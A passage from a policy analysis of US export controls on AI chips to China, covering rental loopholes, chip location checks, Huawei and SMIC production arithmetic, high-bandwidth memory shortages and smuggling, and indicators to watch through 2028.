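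Enforcement may be difficult because the main requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese company can rent chips through a front company just as it can buy them through one. Chipmakers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that the government has been cutting back on training and outreach even as it raises fines. BIS must also enforce a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

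Data centres that already serve Chinese customers are the hardest case. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat mainly to companies that need more chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable", so companies may challenge them.

The rule does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported on 9 December that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centres. The US can monitor this use more easily than rental in Malaysia and could cut it off more quickly, but the compute is just as useful for training a model.

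### Checking where chips are

Checks that time a chip's answers to a trusted server, one of the methods discussed for the Chip Security Act, would help against smuggling because they do not rely on documents. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to write and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is little compared with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. However, the checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they cannot track chips in transit.

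The main technical problem is that response times vary even when a chip is where it should be. The checker has to allow for the slowest legitimate response, and a smuggler can use that extra time to relay messages between an approved site and a chip farther away. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, the chip could be about 100 kilometres farther away for every extra millisecond allowed.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated using response times to check the location of chips with a built-in 5G radio. On an ordinary 5G network, the slowest replies from chips at their reported location took about 39 milliseconds longer than the fastest. That variation could hide a distance of 3,900 kilometres, more than the roughly 2,600 from Singapore to Shenzhen. On a special low-delay network, the difference was 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide only 260 kilometres. But this design requires new chips and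 a private 5G network at every data centre, and nobody has built it yet.

A simpler proposal is to ask owners to send in a few randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing, the chance that a request for *n* chips includes at least one of the missing ones is

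1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs really were missing, asking the company to show ten chosen at random would have exposed this 99% of the time. If an owner had diverted only 5% of its chips, checking ten would reveal the diversion about 40% of the time, and checking 60 would reveal it about 95% of the time. BIS could therefore detect large-scale diversion fairly easily if it had a reliable list of who owns which chips, which it does not have today.

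### What the leaks imply for policy

Lowering the performance limits would do little to stop smuggling. The US has never allowed Nvidia to sell the B200 to China, but smugglers moved it anyway. A lower limit would also give them more kinds of chip to smuggle. The $1 billion trade of 2025 took place while the H20 was unavailable, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US agreed to allow H20 sales again. This is an argument for selling China older chips, although the effect may not have lasted once Beijing restricted the H20.

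Renting restricted chips was legal, so only a new rule could stop it. Supporters of stricter controls were right about this gap, which BIS identified in October 2023, three years before it acted.

Export controls can have an effect even when many chips get through, though some people see the leaks as a reason to drop the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that they can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. A laboratory that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, and halving its compute delays it by about six to eight months. Dropping the controls would remove this disadvantage and let Chinese companies order as many of the newest chips as they could afford.

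Better enforcement could make a larger difference. Rhodium Group estimates that American companies will have about 6 times as much compute as Chinese ones in 2027. The ratio would rise to 12 if the US enforced its rules on smuggling and rental and stopped licensing the H200. By the same conversion, that would delay Chinese laboratories by another six to eight months. Rhodium Group thinks a half-hearted mixture of policies is more likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

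Before October 2023, Chinese companies had little need to smuggle chips because they could legally buy the H800, so a stricter limit would have mattered more than better enforcement. But a stricter limit would probably also have started large-scale smuggling a year earlier, which would have offset some of the benefit. Since then, the limits on the best chips have been strict enough, and Chinese companies have gained access to them mostly through weak enforcement and legal rental.

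## Whether China can make enough AI chips of its own

Stopping chip smuggling and rentals would matter less if Chinese companies could buy enough good chips made in China. Each chip needs a design, a factory that can print very small circuits, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging that joins the processor to the memory, and software for programmers. The scarcest of these five limits the total supply.

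The table relies mainly on CSIS for early 2025 and on a 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI for the later column.

| Requirement | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C | Ascend 950 in mass production |
| Advanced manufacturing | SMIC: about 20,000 wafers a month, 20% yield on AI chips | Estimates range from under 20,000 wafers to 60,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Almost no Chinese output; a large foreign stockpile | CXMT and XMC starting up; the stockpile nearly gone |
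| Packaging | About 75% of 910Cs survived it | Experienced companies, but not enough advanced capacity |
| Software | DeepSeek judged Huawei's CANN years from viable | CANN works for inference and some training |

Chip design is China's smallest problem. Huawei had a 7-nanometre AI chip ready for TSMC to manufacture in 2020, before the US cut off its access to TSMC. Its Chinese rival Cambricon wanted to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but only about one die in five met its standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate sales in China as Nvidia retreated. Both depend on SMIC to make their chips, and industry sources told CSIS that Huawei has enough influence there to limit how many wafers its competitors get.

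### From wafers to chips

A foundry prints many dies on each round silicon wafer, then cuts them apart. Outsiders estimate the output of AI chips like this:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × share of wafers used for AI chips × share that survives packaging ÷ dies per chip

By CSIS's figures, SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Each wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, and 20% of them work, so SMIC could make 320,000 working dies a month. An Ascend 910C needs two dies, and 75% of the chips survive packaging. That comes to 120,000 chips a month, or 1.44 million a year, if SMIC made nothing else.

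Huawei actually produced far fewer chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts its total at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, many of them with dies made by TSMC. SMIC used most of its advanced wafers for other products, especially phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable to make. If SMIC had used only a tenth of those wafers for Ascend chips, it would have made enough dies for 144,000 910Cs a year.

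The yield is also in dispute. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had risen to 40%, which would double all these results, but CSIS's sources said it was still 20%. CSIS suggests the higher figure may include dies that work at reduced performance.

### Why the lack of EUV machines matters

Lithography machines print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. SMIC's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. The DUV wavelength is too long to print the finest layers in one exposure, so SMIC splits each of these layers into several patterns and prints them one after another.

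Every extra exposure takes machine time and requires more etching and coating, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. The patterns must line up within a few nanometres, and each additional step can ruin a die. The Asia Society article cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip. That delay also makes engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has helped.

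Defects hurt large dies the most. If they fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

e^(−*D* × *A*)

An Ascend 910B die measures 6.65 square centimetres, so a 20% yield implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, a phone processor of 1.37 square centimetres would have a 72% yield, just above the 50% to 70% that CSIS reports for Huawei's phone chips. Even TSMC had a yield of about 41.5% when it began making Nvidia's GPUs at 7 nanometres in 2020. Nvidia could sell many of the flawed GPUs with the faulty parts switched off, but Huawei has found little demand for such chips.

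Huawei probably shrank its dies for this reason. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 4 square centimetres each. About 143 of these fit on a wafer, and at the same defect rate 38% would work, so SMIC would get about 54 good dies from a wafer instead of 16. But smaller dies hold fewer circuits. The 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with 12,800 for its predecessor, the 910C, although each wafer yields roughly twice as much processing power in total.

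Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030. Until then, Huawei hopes to fit more circuits into the same area by stacking two layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first in phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not plan an Ascend chip with stacked layers until 2030.

### The calculation for 2026

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by a factor of three. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put the figure for all of China at under 20,000 in February. UBS put capacity for all chips at 28 nanometres or below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The 7-nanometre lines can be only part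 of that capacity, so the lower estimate seems more plausible for early 2026.

| | 910C, early 2025 | 950, low capacity | 950, high capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 | 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| Working dies a month | 320,000 | 1.09 million | 3.26 million |
| Chips a year if SMIC made nothing else | 1.44 million | 4.9 million | 14.7 million |

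The last two columns are based on the assumptions that SMIC's newer process has the same defect rate as the old one and that packaging losses have not changed. Either assumption could be wrong.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 (about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs). If SMIC made all the dies, this would take a little over 10,000 wafers a month, or about half of the low estimate of SMIC's capacity. SMIC also has to make phone processors and Cambricon's chips, but it still seems able to make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use.

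Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That is enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips, about half of Epoch AI's total. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The sources may be counting different things, and Huawei does not publish its production figures.

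### Why memory may be the tighter limit

High-bandwidth memory consists of thin memory dies stacked on top of each other and connected by thousands of vertical wires. Huawei's 910C needs eight of these stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks before the American ban took full effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and the deadline. This was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stacks in 2026.

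Chinese manufacturers cannot yet replace it. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production according to where the memory comes from:

| Chips | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
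| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

By this estimate, only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, and even that share may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites brokers who expected large deliveries of the 950DT to start at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. If most of those deliveries slip into 2027, Huawei's total for 2026 will be closer to 1.2 million chips.

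Huawei also sells HBM under its own name, but has not said who makes it. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei engineers will present a new design in February 2027 with twice as many data connections as the current standard. A conference paper is good evidence that Huawei can design such memory, but little evidence of how many stacks a factory can make.

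Meanwhile, Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays this from The Information, which spoke to smugglers and Huawei customers. One smuggler uses the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. His company designs nearly useless processors, has foreign packaging firms attach HBM to them, and ships the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp during removal.

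A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The 960DT needs 288 gigabytes of memory. If a unit holds 36 gigabytes, each chip would need eight units, costing about $32,000, which is more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an entire 950DT. These prices come from an anonymous broker, but such a steep increase is hard to explain unless memory is very scarce.

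The memory shortage should ease. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI thinks that by then, weaker processors will be limiting Huawei about as much as the lack of memory.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. But they would have the processing power of only 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much processing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's margin of error. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result in December 2025. It put Huawei's total processing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in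 the first year and 4 million in the second.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies supplied would raise Huawei's output to 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, or about $300 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price.

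These comparisons leave out Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but also American ones such as Google and AMD. They are good evidence that China will not match American computing power in the next few years, but less useful for judging whether a Chinese laboratory can train a strong model. Even 880,000 H100-equivalents would be a third more than the central estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and equal to about 430 clusters like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. CSIS argues in its study of the compute gap that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one leading laboratory.

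### Ascend chips for inference and training

Huawei's chips compare best with Nvidia's on inference, where memory bandwidth matters most. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar. Epoch AI had to guess the 950DT's price, and the comparison ignores electricity and software.

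The cheaper 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but needs less bandwidth than the second stage, generating the answer. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating answers.

Training is harder because thousands of chips must work as one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia links 72 GPUs in a rack. By the TPP measure, Huawei's system has about a fifth more processing power than 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

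Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. All 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once, but in Huawei's system, data between distant chips has to pass through several shared links, which can become congested. Engineers can reduce the congestion by keeping most communication between neighbouring chips, but this takes good software. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much congestion slows the system.

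Software has been a serious weakness. In 2024, Huawei's own employees told the Financial Times that its CANN software was "difficult and unstable to use". DeepSeek later tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI says DeepSeek could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The Ascend 950 should be easier to program, because Huawei added support for CUDA's style of programming. Still, Google needed two to three years to see real benefits from moving its AI work from Nvidia's GPUs to its own chips, despite investing heavily.

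### Training DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips

In June 2026 a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Huawei 910C chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Post-training adjusts a finished model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. The team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, which is much more demanding than running the model or adjusting a small part of it.

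*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) notes that the news came from the Shenzhen government. Huawei is based there, but the claim is plausible because post-training can take much less computing than main training. For V3, teaching the model to follow instructions took about 0.2% as many chip-hours as the main run. The 1,000 Ascends also had only about 40% of the processing power of the V3 cluster. The result suggests that Huawei's software can now handle a very large model, but it does not show whether thousands more chips could run together for months.

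A Chinese newspaper, citing industry sources, reported that DeepSeek will train its next main model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls the plan "a crucial test" of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Liang Wenfeng told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, so those chips may suit DeepSeek's models better.

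DeepSeek would probably need a cluster of more than 10,000 Ascend chips to train V5. DePue's analysis of V4-Pro's weights suggests that DeepSeek trained that model on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. Matching their processing power would take about 10,000 to 12,500 Ascend 950s, and V5 may well be larger than V4-Pro.

Huawei should be able to supply that many chips, but keeping them all working is hard. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every 44 hours, and a cluster of 10,000 about every four. Each failure can interrupt the whole run, and engineers then have to restart from a saved copy. Larger clusters also spend more time moving data. A Beijing chip investor quoted by CSIS said in early 2025 that "the bottleneck at the moment isn't getting the chips" but making them work together.

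The brokers cited by CFi.CN are more optimistic. They say several developers have tested the 950DT and found it can support training models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters. But brokers have a reason to promote Chinese chip stocks, and a test on a few chips would not reveal most of the problems that arise in a large cluster.

### Whether the controls sped China up or slowed it down

China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before October 2022, but some of the largest investments came afterwards.

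| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | China begins large-scale state funding for semiconductors |
| 2019 | Beijing tells government offices to replace foreign technology within three years |
| 2020 | The US cuts Huawei off from TSMC |
| July 2021 | SMIC starts making 7-nanometre chips |
| October 2022 | The first US controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools |
| 2022 to 2024 | Huawei's yearly spending on chipmaking tools rises from almost nothing to $7.3 billion |
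| May 2024 | China starts the third round of its national chip fund, which invests $2 billion in CXMT |
| February 2025 | Huawei's founder tells Xi that a network of 2,000 companies aims for 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 |
| February 2026 | Nikkei reports a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within two years |

The 2022 controls cannot have caused SMIC to develop its 7-nanometre process, because SMIC was already using it more than a year earlier. Huawei's increased spending is better evidence that restrictions sped up China's chipmaking. By 2024 Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools, according to Patel and colleagues. But losing TSMC as a supplier in 2020 had already given Huawei a reason to build its own factories, and the AI boom that followed ChatGPT would have increased demand for its chips anyway. Some of the spending was also stockpiling, which brings purchases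 forward without necessarily increasing the total.

The evidence that the controls reduced output is stronger. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese HBM. For the first number, they assume that SMIC would have used all its leading capacity for Ascends, so it is probably too high. They also favour strict controls. Even so, the restriction on memory must have reduced Huawei's production a lot, or its customers would not be paying smugglers $4,000 a unit.

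The restrictions on lithography also limited what SMIC could make. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020, and with them SMIC could have made denser chips in fewer steps. If the US had never restricted Huawei, TSMC could have kept making Huawei's chips after 2020. Huawei would then have had better chips and more of them, but China would have had less reason to learn to make its own.

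The controls therefore seem to have increased the share of its AI chips that China makes itself while reducing the total computing power available to it. The loss of computing power is the larger effect for now, and on Epoch AI's forecasts it will remain so through 2028. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese memory makers and toolmakers improve enough to supply the whole industry, so the controls look better to someone who expects the decisive AI systems to arrive before then.

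Limits on tools and memory hold Huawei back directly, but some of the tools are still easy to buy. Epoch AI finds that US controls do not cover most of the machines needed to stack processor dies, including those made by the leading supplier, the Dutch company Besi. China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. As of September 2025, the US had not yet put the Chinese memory maker CXMT on the Entity List.

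### What would count as evidence by 2028

Both sides have made forecasts specific enough to check. Nikkei's sources describe a plan to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds that some expect another 500,000 by 2030. If all 100,000 wafers a month went to AI chips and memory were plentiful, they would be enough for about 24 million Ascend 950s a year at the yields assumed above, equivalent to roughly 12 million H100s.

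| Measure | Result that would suggest China can replace Nvidia | Result that would suggest the controls are working |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month, early 2028 | About 100,000 | Well under 60,000 |
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM, 2028 | Several million H100-equivalents | About 1 million or less |
| Huawei's processing power as a share of Nvidia's | Rising above 4% | Falling to 1% or 2% |
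| Main training of DeepSeek's V5 | Completed on 10,000 or more Ascends, with results close to the best American models | Long delays, or a return to Nvidia |

SMIC has started to expand but seems to have little spare capacity. TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and that three new plants would make chips for Huawei. In August, TrendForce reported that SMIC's factories, including those for older chips, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company was reconsidering its expansion plans.

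DeepSeek could well train V5 on Ascends while Huawei's total output remains at 1% or 2% of Nvidia's. One good laboratory would then have a domestic supply of training chips, but China as a whole would still be short of computing power. If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, outsiders could use DePue's method to check them for traces of an Nvidia chip.
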